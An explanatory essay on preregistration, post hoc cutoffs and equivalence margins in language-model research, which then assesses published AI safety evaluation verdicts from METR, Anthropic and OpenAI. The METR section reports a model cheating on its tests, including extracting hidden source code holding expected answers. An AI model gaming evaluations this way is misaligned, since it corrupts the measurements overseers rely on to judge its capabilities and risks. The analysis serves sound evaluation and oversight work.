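*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents a debate between two invented philosophers about whether researchers in natural language processing (NLP) should preregister their studies. Zeny argues that preregistration would separate tests from explorations, and that reviewers who judge a study before its results exist can't hold a negative result against it. Socart objects that many NLP projects start from a wish to understand a model, or from a gut feeling, rather than an explicit hypothesis. For example, one study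 found that a multilingual model transfers knowledge best between languages with similar structures, and nobody could have listed all its findings in advance. Zeny answers that researchers can label such work exploratory. Socart suspects that if registered studies gain prestige, supervisors will steer students towards safe, predictable hypotheses.

Socart also argues that researchers can explore first and register afterwards. Suppose Hippocrates examines ten wounded soldiers to learn whether the heart is the seat of compassion and the brain the seat of reason. He sees that only the second idea fits and registers only that one. Zeny proposes registering before anyone collects data, but Socart points out that most NLP studies reuse old datasets. The researcher avoids part of this problem by writing new questions, though she can still explore the model's behaviour on other questions before registering.

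Socart also objects that preregistration lets people claim an idea without doing the work, which may discourage others from pursuing it. Stricter checks that prevent false discoveries will also prevent some true ones. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration is worth these drawbacks only where mistakes are dangerous, as in medical or legal applications. Elsewhere, they expect other researchers to correct errors quickly. This is a reasonable way to decide when a journal should require preregistration, but a weaker reason for a researcher not to preregister voluntarily, since a plan for a study as simple as the one on wrong opinions fits on a page.

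Maziarz argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that researchers can design a plan to produce the result they want, even if the plan is complete and they follow it exactly. He calls this pre-hacking. Results often depend on small details of design, and experienced researchers know which ones help. In a trial of an older antihistamine, for example, they can register a comparison with either a sugar pill or a substance that dries the mouth as the drug does. Patients on the sugar pill may realise they are not getting the drug and report less improvement, so comparing the drug with a sugar pill makes it look better.

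Maziarz is mainly concerned with fields where many teams compete. Journals reward findings that differ from earlier ones, so each team has a reason to register a slightly different design. Every team may be honest, but together they search through designs much as a single p-hacker would. He also finds the evidence on preregistration mixed. Detailed plans seem to have reduced p-hacking in economics experiments, but Van den Akker and colleagues found that about half of preregistered psychology experiments left at least one planned hypothesis unreported.

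Maziarz fears that a whole field could produce misleading confirmations, but with a language model one researcher could do so alone by trying 20 designs in an afternoon, registering the most favourable and confirming it on new questions. As possible remedies, Maziarz mentions testing only effects large enough to survive changes in design, allowing for differences between studies when judging whether a result has replicated, and analysing all reasonable versions of a study together. Vaccaro similarly suggests registering a set of prompts or models, with a rule for combining the results. The researcher can do this without adding questions by writing ten wordings of the user's opinion, assigning each at random to 50 of her 500 questions and basing the verdict on the overall rise. She could still choose ten unusually persuasive wordings, so she also has to disclose how she chose them.

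### A registration for the running example

She files the following page with a public registry and attaches the questions, prompts and analysis code. The model's name and the pilot results are invented for this example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On English general-knowledge questions with a documented answer, examplechat-2026-09-01 endorses a wrong opinion at least 5 percentage points more often when the user has stated it than when the prompt contains only the question. |
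| Reason for the cutoff | Asking again without the opinion costs 1 cent per wrong opinion, and correcting an endorsed error costs 20 cents. |
| Settings | Temperature 1, no system prompt, at most 300 tokens per reply, a new conversation for every request. |
| Questions | 500 new questions on 25 topics, each asked once with the opinion and once without. |
| Wordings | Ten, attached in full, with 50 questions assigned to each by the attached random draw. |
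| Scoring | The option that the model chooses at the end of its reply. A reply that chooses nothing counts as non-endorsement in both conditions. |
| Missing replies | Up to three retries after a server error, and none after a reply of any kind. A question that still lacks a reply drops out. More than ten such questions void the run. |
| Analysis | Endorsement rate with the opinion minus the rate without it, and a 90% interval extending 1.645 standard errors to either side. |
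| Verdict | Supported if the whole interval lies above 5 points, refuted if it lies below 5, and inconclusive if it contains or touches 5. |
| Validity checks | Two readers agree with the parser on at least 95 of 100 replies. The model restates the opinion correctly in at least 95% of 100 sampled prompts. An instruction to agree raises endorsement by at least 30 points on 50 extra questions. The provider reports the same version before and after. Any failure voids the run without a verdict. |
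| Expected performance | If answers differ in 18% of pairs, the study refutes the claim 84% of the time at a true rise of 0 and supports it 85% of the time at 10. At 5, it is inconclusive 90% of the time. |
| Sample size | All 500 questions in one run, with no additions afterwards. |
| Pilots | 200 other questions without opinions, on this version: 24% endorsement. Fourteen draft wordings on 20 other questions, on an older version: four dropped because the model misread them. All pilot answers attached. |
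| Exploratory analyses | Differences between topics and between wordings. |
| Changes | Dated amendments, with reasons. |
| Publication | The verdict, estimate, interval and every reply, whatever the result. |
| Declaration | Before this registration, the researcher has sent no prompt containing a user's opinion to this version of the model. |

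## Cutoffs chosen or changed after the results are seen

The researcher's registration fixes her cutoff at 5 points. Suppose she had instead left the cutoff blank until she saw the results. She could then set it below whatever rise she found and keep her claim, however small the rise. She could write 5 after an estimate of 6 points, or 1 after an estimate of 1.2, arguing that one extra error per hundred wrong opinions is serious in an app with many users.

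### What "supported" is worth

The harm depends on how freely she can choose the cutoff. The table assumes 500 questions, ignores exact ties, and counts the claim as supported if the estimate reaches the cutoff. The last column is for a reader who starts by thinking that no rise and a rise of 8 points are equally likely, and who learns only that the verdict was "supported".

| How she sets the cutoff | Supported if the opinion has no effect | Supported if it adds 8 points | Reader's probability of the 8-point rise |
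|---|---|---|---|
| 5, fixed beforehand | 0.4% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 1, 2 or 5, chosen afterwards | 30% | over 99.9% | 77% |
| Anything above zero, chosen afterwards | 50% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| Anything, in either direction | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, she also waits until she has seen the results to say whether she predicted a rise or a fall. Every result then supports her prediction, whether or not the opinion has any effect, so the reader learns nothing from the verdict.

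Choosing among cutoffs of 1, 2 and 5 after seeing the results amounts to having a cutoff of 1, since any estimate that reaches 2 or 5 also reaches 1. Readers can't see this if the estimate is 5.5 and the paper mentions only the cutoff of 5.

In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence, data support a claim only if they come from a test that would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. She calls such a test severe. If the opinion has no effect, the claim goes unsupported 99.6% of the time under the fixed cutoff, 70% of the time with a choice of three cutoffs, and never under the freest rule.

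The same data can test one claim severely and another poorly. If the true rise were 2 points, the researcher would have got an estimate below 6 about 98% of the time, so an estimate of 6 is good evidence that the rise exceeds 2. If the true rise were 5, she would have got an estimate below 6 only 70% of the time, so the claim that the rise exceeds 5 has passed a much weaker test. These percentages assume that she would have examined the same two claims whatever the estimate had been.

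Requiring the whole 90% interval to lie above the cutoff limits the harm. If the opinion has no effect, her interval will lie above some positive cutoff in only 5% of studies. But she originally claimed that the rise was large enough to matter. If the true rise is 3 points, that claim is false, and with the cutoff fixed at 5 she would wrongly support it in 0.4% of studies. If she can lower the cutoff to 2 or 1 after seeing the results and still call the rise "large enough to matter", she will wrongly support the claim in about 28% of studies.

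Someone who wants to show that an effect is negligible can wait to see the confidence interval, then set the equivalence margin just beyond the end farthest from zero. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) describe this practice in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* and note that an analyst who follows it finds equivalence every time.

### Several respectable numbers

If a field already accepts several cutoffs, a researcher can pick whichever suits her results. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) warns that where more than one significance level is standard, researchers are likely to choose between them after seeing the p-value, which often invalidates the test. It mentions a suggestion that a single level has lasted so long partly because it prevents this.

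An example in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) shows how badly a significance level can mislead when an analyst chooses it after seeing the p-value. The analyst claims significance at the 1% level if the p-value is 0.01 or less, and otherwise tests at 5%. Readers would expect a test at the 1% level to give a false alarm in 1% of studies where no effect exists. But when no effect exists, every result she reports at the 1% level is a false alarm, because she uses that level only when the p-value is already low enough to be significant.

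Studies of language models have no standard margin. Singh's audit of compressed models used 2 points and Jhang's study of judgment biases used 5, each for its own purpose. A researcher who has already seen an interval from −3 to 4 could cite Jhang's margin as precedent and leave out Singh's, because the interval fits within 5 points but not within 2.

### Whether the order of prediction and data matters

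On one Bayesian view, this concern with timing is misplaced, because a Bayes factor does not depend on when a hypothesis was written down. The researcher's estimate favours a rise of 5 points over no rise by a factor of about 140, whether she proposed the 5-point rise a month ago or this morning.

The history of science gives this view some support. Choi recounts in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein developed general relativity, yet scientists regard it as strong evidence for the theory. Most philosophers in this debate therefore no longer ask which came first, but whether the theorist used the data to construct the theory, which Einstein had not done with Mercury's orbit. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts built into a hypothesis provide no evidence for it, because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".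 The same argument applies to an estimate when the cutoff is placed just below it after the results are seen.

Alan Musgrave found a problem with this answer too. Suppose two scientists propose the same theory, but only one of them used a certain set of data to devise it. It would be odd if those data supported the theory only when the other scientist proposed it.

Patrick Maher proposed a solution using an example of 99 coin flips. Peter correctly predicts every flip beforehand, while Adel only records the results. Both then predict that the next flip will land heads. We should give Adel's prediction a probability of one half, but Peter's a probability close to 1, because he evidently has a reliable method. A guesser would get all 99 flips right about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so even someone who had given Peter a one-in-a-trillion chance of having such a method should now believe that he has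 one.

Maher's argument is Bayesian, so the two sides are closer than they seem. The date of a hypothesis does not change how well it fits the data, but it is evidence about how someone arrived at it. That evidence matters most to a reader who sees only a verdict. A reader who has all 1,000 of the model's replies can apply her own cutoff instead of the researcher's, though she still can't see any runs the researcher left out.

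One successful prediction is much less informative than 99, and a track record is informative only if it includes the failures. Choi cites an estimate by Ensinck and Lakens that nearly half of the preregistrations on OSF are unpublished, and that a quarter are unpublished because there was no clear positive result.

### What the researcher knew when she made the change

Researchers often depart from their plans. According to research that Choi cites, they do so most often in how they collect and analyse their sample. How much a change matters depends on which results the researchers had seen when they made it.

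If a researcher corrects her plan before sending any requests to the model, she only needs to date the correction. A change made after she has seen some data, but not the data that bear on the choice, needs more explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) reports such a case, in which a program crashed and processed one of 500 maths problems twice, with different answers. Before calculating what difference it would make, Cochran decided to keep the first copy. This choice moved one result from 7.52 to 7.50 points.

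A change made after the relevant result is seen is the hardest to trust, but the timing alone doesn't determine whether the cutoff is valid. Campbell and Gustafson argue that an equivalence test is valid as long as the margin is independent of the data. They describe a trial of an inhaled insulin that failed to show superiority over another treatment. The company had set no margin for showing that its drug was not much worse. After the trial, a reviewer at the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied a margin that was already standard for insulins before the trial, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of blood sugar. The interval for the difference between the treatments reached only 0.3, and the agency accepted the claim that the drug was not much worse.

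If the researcher had forgotten to set a cutoff in advance, she could approximate one by giving the company's costs to a colleague who hadn't seen the results and asking the colleague to choose the cutoff.

Changes made after a result are easier to judge if researchers record them before using them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, added dated amendments to a public plan, each before running the calculations it allowed. This stops a researcher from trying five new rules and then recording only the one that worked, but results she has already seen can still influence which rule she tries.

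### A margin chosen after the estimate

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether the price of Bitcoin will be higher in 30 days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. They answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel of market figures and 37.6% with a longer one. When Aggarwal replaced the six technical indicators on the longer panel with values from the wrong date, the models answered 38.3% of the time. This was 0.7 points more than with the correct values, with a 90% interval from −2.1 to 3.1. Because the interval lies within 5 points of zero, Aggarwal reported that the correct and misdated panels had equivalent effects.

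The main text calls the 5-point margin "pre-specified". An appendix, however, explains that Aggarwal chose it after seeing the estimate and that readers should treat it as "a descriptive convention". The admission lets readers discount the label and work out which margins each comparison would have passed:

| Comparison with the real panel | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Smallest margin that shows equivalence |
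|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators replaced, 12 models | +0.7 | −2.1 to 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Whole panel invented, 12 models | −0.8 | −4.5 to 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Indicators replaced, 7 models that respond to panels | +1.2 | −3.6 to 5.4 | 5.4 |
| The same 7 models, 48 new events | +2.6 | −0.7 to 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Indicators replaced, 3 Claude models | +11.1 | 4.2 to 18.1 | 18.1 |

A margin of 3 points would have removed every finding of equivalence, and a margin of 6 would have added two. The choice of models also affects whether equivalence is found. Five of the twelve never changed their behaviour, four because they never answered and one because it always did. Their differences are exactly zero, so a margin of 5 points on the average across all twelve allows an average difference of about 8.6 points across the other seven.

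The run on 48 new events comes closest to a fresh test of the late margin, and it does not show equivalence among the seven responsive models. If the other five had stayed constant again, the interval for all twelve would have been about −0.4 to 3.4, which would have shown equivalence. Aggarwal falls back on a narrower claim, that among models that respond to such panels, false indicators work at least as well as real ones. This claim doesn't depend on the 5-point margin, and the new events support it fairly well, since their interval makes it unlikely that the false indicators were even 1 point less effective.

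### A correction that the code left out

Cochran ran a preregistered replication of Zhao's work on how a model's uncertainty changes as it reasons. After each step in the model's solution to a maths problem, a program has the model finish the problem five times and measures how much the answers disagree. Zhao had found that answers are more often correct when this disagreement doesn't rise at any step.

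Cochran registered five hypotheses and planned to apply Holm's correction for multiple tests to three of them, but the analysis code omitted it. Cochran applied the correction later and listed the omission among the study's deviations. No verdict changed, because the largest p-value was 0.0000092 and Holm's strictest threshold for five tests is 0.01. The omission could have mattered only if some p-value had fallen between 0.01 and 0.05. The registration also left unclear whether a hypothesis tested on two benchmarks counted once or twice, but the p-values are so small that either count gives the same verdicts.

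Another repair did change a verdict. Cochran had predicted that a trained filter would produce fewer false positives than trusting every answer whose disagreement never rose, provided that both methods accepted the same share of answers. But many answers had tied scores, and the code accepted tied answers in whole groups, so on one benchmark the filter accepted 87% of the answers instead of 59%. With ties handled this way, the filter reduced false positives by 1.1 points on that benchmark and 11.9 on the other, and both intervals included zero. Cochran then broke the ties at random so that the shares matched. The reductions became 1.4 points (interval 0.3 to 2.8) and 15.5 points (2.7 to 31.3), and the prediction counted as supported.

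The new calculation follows the registration more closely than the original code did, and the rule for ties does not depend on which answers are correct. But Cochran chose that rule after finding that the original comparison was wrong, and researchers have less reason to look for mistakes in code that has produced the result they hoped for. Cochran reported both sets of figures, so readers can treat the support as provisional.

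The paper also lists six planned analyses that Cochran didn't run. One was a test of other ways to divide the text into steps, and its omission matters more than the missing correction. The registered program recognised a new step by a blank line, although the prompt asked only for each step on its own line. As a result, the program discarded 14% of one model's answers on one benchmark. Dividing the text differently might change some of the estimates.

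### What to do about a bad cutoff

Suppose the researcher's registered run gives a rise of 6 points, with a 90% interval from 2.9 to 9.1. The company's engineers then mention the cheaper remedy, an instruction to disregard the student's opinion. With that option, as the earlier calculation showed, the company's decisions change at 2 and 8 points instead of 5, so she registered the wrong cutoff. She can deal with this in five steps:

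1. She reports the registered verdict, which is that the result is inconclusive about a rise of 5 points.
2. She explains the fault without referring to the result. The instruction was available however the model behaved, so she would have had to make the same correction after an estimate of 1 or 12.
3. She shows the verdict at other cutoffs. Her result supports the claim for any cutoff below 2.9, refutes it for any above 9.1 and is inconclusive in between.
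4. She labels the new cutoffs of 2 and 8 exploratory, including the finding that the rise exceeds 2.
5. She registers them and tests them on new questions, leaving the old ones out of the analysis.

For the last step, she shouldn't assume that the true rise is 6, since her estimate may be too high. If the true rise is 5, about 1,220 new questions, costing about $12, will give her 80% power to show that it exceeds 2 and the same power to show that it is below 8.

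Statisticians disagree about how much the third step can establish by itself. Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that researchers should report the limit their data support instead of a verdict at one cutoff. Here, the researcher would report that the rise exceeds 2.9 points. She did not choose 2.9 in advance, but the method that produced it gives a true statement in 95% of studies.

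Campbell and Gustafson discuss an objection by Ng. If the true rise is 6, an identical second study has only an even chance of again showing a rise above 2.9, which is low for a finding presented as confirmed. Koobs and Koning reply that a procedure should be judged by how well it serves decision-makers. They recommend a test at a fixed cutoff only when the loss depends solely on which side of the cutoff the effect falls. Each extra point adds 20 cents per hundred wrong opinions to the company's loss, so the interval is more useful to it than a pass-or-fail verdict.

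The limit is reliable only if the researcher fixes the confidence level beforehand. If she can lower it from 95% to 70% after seeing the data, the limit rises from 2.9 to 5.0, and her original claim appears to succeed. Koobs and Koning offer a method that remains valid when she chooses the level afterwards. It uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Allowing this choice makes the limits more cautious. With one simple version, she could claim at the 95% level only that the rise exceeds about 1.4 points.

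### When keeping the cutoff is worse

Keeping a planned cutoff can also be a mistake. Almost no result may be able to reach it, as with the confidence threshold that Fafuła replaced in the abliteration study, or it may be too easy to reach. Before training a small model to decline unanswerable questions, Aggarwal set a target of 42 for the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones. Three quarters of the test questions turned out to be unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would have scored 75 − 25 = 50 and passed. Aggarwal sensibly switched to a measure on which such a model scores zero, but the paper leaves out the trained model's scores on the old measure. Reporting them would have shown that the switch wasn't hiding a failure.

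Keeping a bad cutoff can be dangerous when people rely on the verdict. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of ximelagatran, a drug for preventing strokes. Each trial had to show that the drug was at most 2 percentage points worse than the standard treatment, and both did. But an FDA advisory committee judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage. Setting the margin early showed that the company had not fitted it to the results, but it did not show that an extra 2 in every hundred patients having a stroke or similar clot would be acceptable.

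In guidance that Campbell and Gustafson quote, European regulators let a company claim a narrower margin than it planned if its interval fits, but don't let it widen the margin to make the interval fit. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this gives companies a reason to plan the widest margin they can. Whether a change is stricter also depends on the verdict, because raising the researcher's cutoff makes her claim harder to support but easier to refute.

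Singh returned to the registered margin in the compression audit because the departure from it came from misreading the plan. But the researcher's plan itself contains a mistake, and the company shouldn't act on the wrong cutoff while it waits for her second test. Adding the instruction would save the company about 9 cents per hundred wrong opinions if the true rise is 2.9 points and 71 cents if it is 9.1. At 9.1, the second request would save only 11 cents more. The company can therefore add the instruction now, while her registered verdict remains "inconclusive".

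## Judging published verdicts from AI safety evaluations

The company in the example can read the researcher's registration, her corrections and all 1,000 of the model's replies. People who read the verdict of an AI safety evaluation usually see far less, although more may depend on the verdict, which can determine whether a developer releases a model. The same developer has often chosen the criterion, run the test and kept the data.

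### Seven questions

A reader can still learn a good deal by asking seven questions:

1. Was the criterion public before the result? If not, someone may have fitted it to the result.
2. Who set it? A developer can choose a convenient threshold years in advance.
3. What units does it use? A large change in one unit can be a small change in another.
4. Could the result have failed it? Some possible result should have led to the opposite verdict.
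5. How does the rule treat uncertainty, and what follows from an inconclusive result?
6. Who did the measuring, and can anyone else check it?
7. What happened at the boundary? People are most tempted to change a threshold, a scoring rule or a definition when a result comes close to it.

A verdict can be correct even if the answers are poor, but readers then have to take more of it on trust.

### Whether models help novices in a laboratory

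*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the sequence, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.76).

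The trial does well on most of the seven questions. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the participants started work, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. Hong and colleagues later replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes, and they lowered the passing mark for one task to a fifth of its original value. They made both changes before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour either one.

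The trial was less well suited to showing that models don't help. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and only five people in the internet group finished. The model group would have needed 13 successes, or 17%, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing and 73% power to detect a tripling.

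Whether the result excludes the effect that the trial was meant to detect depends on the units. In percentage points, the planned effect was a rise of 21.6, which the data clearly exclude, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 7. As a ratio, the same effect was a 2.1-fold increase, which falls within the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result can therefore reassure someone who feared that two in five novices would succeed with a model's help, at least for these tasks and the models of mid-2025, but it provides very little information about whether models double a novice's chances.

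Hong and colleagues then ran a post hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks in the study, including two outside the main sequence. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence), and that the probability that models help at all is 85.5%. The estimate is useful for planning another trial, but the interval includes both a moderate hindrance and a more than twofold benefit.

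Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. Nobody had defined "substantial" beforehand, and they note that researchers have not agreed on how much help would be meaningful. The trial was inconclusive if a doubling counts as substantial.

The wording is also looser for results near the significance cutoff. On one of the individual tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). This misses the planned 5% level, but the discussion section states that access to models improved performance on that task. Some evidence supports this. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (p = 0.025), and the model group finished the task about six days sooner on average. But the planned main analysis included all participants, and Hong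 and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

### A time horizon that depends on the scoring

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often in its tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored the runs with cheating:

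| Scoring of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the runs with cheating are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The scoring rule therefore determines whether tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% time horizon, at it or within it. We can't tell from any of these rates how many of the four tasks the model could have solved without cheating.

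A confidence interval doesn't include this kind of uncertainty. The interval for the standard rule ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 50 hours, the standard rule would have put GPT-5.6 Sol clearly below the threshold. Excluding the cheating would have given an inconclusive result, and counting it as success would have put the model far above the threshold.

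METR reported all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement, although it had a standard rule and could have presented 11.3 hours as the answer. In effect, it treated the cheating as a failed validity check. It did not say what rate of cheating would void a measurement, so readers can't tell how much it would accept from the next model.

METR still assessed the risk, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The judgment may well be right, but it is a different kind of verdict from a measured horizon. No published cutoff connects the evidence to the conclusion, and anyone relying on the trend would be slow to notice a model that broke it.

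OpenAI also had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says that both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### A threshold not crossed and a milestone reached

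AI developers also try to measure how much AI research their models can take over. If models could do most of this work, their successors might improve faster than people could make them safe. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for this ability. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern".

The criterion in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automated research. To judge whether there is such a speedup, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI.

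Anthropic published these definitions before the verdict but had changed them over the previous 16 months, as its policy page shows (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025, it set one level at the ability to automate entry-level research work and another at the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration. The policy rewritten in February 2026 described a doubling as compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic added that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities overall, not twice the productivity of its researchers.

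Anthropic says the April change only clarified its meaning, after readers pointed out the ambiguity, but the two readings set very different thresholds. Suppose researchers' own work takes up half the time between one advance and the next, and waiting for experiments takes up the other half. If AI doubles the researchers' speed, the total time falls by a quarter and progress speeds up by only a third. That would meet the threshold on one reading and fall far short of it on the other. The first route has also become harder to meet, because it now requires replacing the whole research staff rather than automating entry-level work.

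Anthropic gave two reasons for its verdict: its staff had used Opus 5 extensively and did not find it close to replacing them, and neither its internal measures nor a combined index of test scores showed a doubling caused by AI. It publishes only some of the internal measures, for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't calculate how close the company is to a doubling.

Anthropic had also used a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, since a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up research much. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the tasks, and Anthropic no longer relies on them for its verdict. Dropping them is logically sound, because passing an easy test doesn't prove an ability even though failing it can rule one out. But these were the tests that outsiders could most easily interpret, and now that models pass them, the verdict depends more on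 the judgement of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had written in February that confidently ruling out its earlier threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release that model but thought the process behind it was "breaking down".

Employees' judgements can be weak evidence. For the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to an outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who saw a 40% chance would have chosen the same answer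 as one who saw no chance, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low.

Five employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it pointed out that following up only on answers that implied more risk could bias the result. METR agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests and several months of public use, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

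In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. By March 2026, the goal was an "autonomous" research intern for tasks that would take a person a few days, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced the success, describes the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

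The length of the tasks was therefore public about six months before the announcement. But "autonomous" had become "under human direction", which makes the claim much harder to refute. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This would count against calling the system an autonomous intern, but it fits the September definition. The definition also sets no minimum number of tasks the system must complete and no limit on how often it may fail, so a few successes would satisfy its literal wording.

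Some of OpenAI's evidence measures use rather than ability. Its agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human in the research organization works. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The success rates measure ability more directly, but OpenAI had an AI system judge the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. If agents succeeded on 60 tasks out of 100, failed on 20 and had unclear results on the other 20, the reported rate would be 75%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

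Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade itself. OpenAI argues that the public needs to know how AI is changing research inside the companies, even while the methods are preliminary. It also warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these figures suggest, and wants the law to require all such companies to track their progress publicly. These are good reasons to publish the data, but OpenAI could still have set a criterion that its system might fail. For example, it could have asked outside researchers to choose 100 tasks of two to five days each, and promised to claim success only if its system completed at least half with no more than one intervention per task.

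### When a developer cannot rule something out

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, says that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had critical cyber capabilities. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for dangerous capabilities that it first published in December 2023. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

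OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, but it acted as if Astra might. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring and arranged more testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires.

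This reverses the usual burden of proof. In most tests, the person who claims that an effect exists has to show it, and an inconclusive result changes nothing. Under a precautionary rule, someone has to show that the danger is absent, and an inconclusive result triggers the safeguards. The researcher's own study can illustrate the difference. Suppose the company's safeguard is to ask the model again without the student's opinion. It could do this only if the study supports a rise of at least 5 points, or it could do so unless the study refutes one. With 500 questions, it would add the safeguard this often:

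| True rise | Only if the claim is supported | Unless the claim is refuted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 16% |
| 2 points | 0% | 52% |
| 5 points | 5% | 95% |
| 8 points | 49% | 100% |
| 10 points | 85% | 100% |

The precautionary rule almost never misses a rise that matters, but it often leads the company to add a safeguard that isn't worth its price. Either mistake costs the company about a cent per wrong opinion, so it has little reason to accept so many false alarms.

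Precaution is easier to justify when the possible harm is very large. Safeguards that cost *C* and would prevent a loss *L* are worth having when *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous. If the loss is 100 times the cost, this is true for any probability above 1%, and few evaluations can show that a danger is less likely than that. Precaution also makes more sense when better evidence will arrive soon, and when people can undo the safeguards but not the harm. For example, OpenAI could lift a pause within weeks, but nobody could reverse a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid.

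The burden of proof also affects what a developer gains from weak tests. If safeguards start only when someone has proved the danger, a developer can avoid them by running studies too small to prove it. The trial with novices would not have triggered safeguards under that rule. Under a precautionary rule with a threshold of a twofold increase, the same trial would have triggered them, because its interval reached 2.62. The developer would then have had a reason to pay for a larger trial.

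OpenAI gave similar reasons. It wrote that it had created the framework to plan its response before such capabilities emerged, and that it wanted to tell the public and security experts early about a possible change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that stronger safeguards had become more urgent because of the preliminary evidence on Astra, rapid progress in the company's research, and an earlier incident with its agents.

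On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical level. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The precaution came 25 days before this firm finding. One correct alarm doesn't show that the rule works well, because a company that raised an alarm over every new model would also have been right about Astra. Readers would need to know how often OpenAI raises an alarm that later evidence contradicts.

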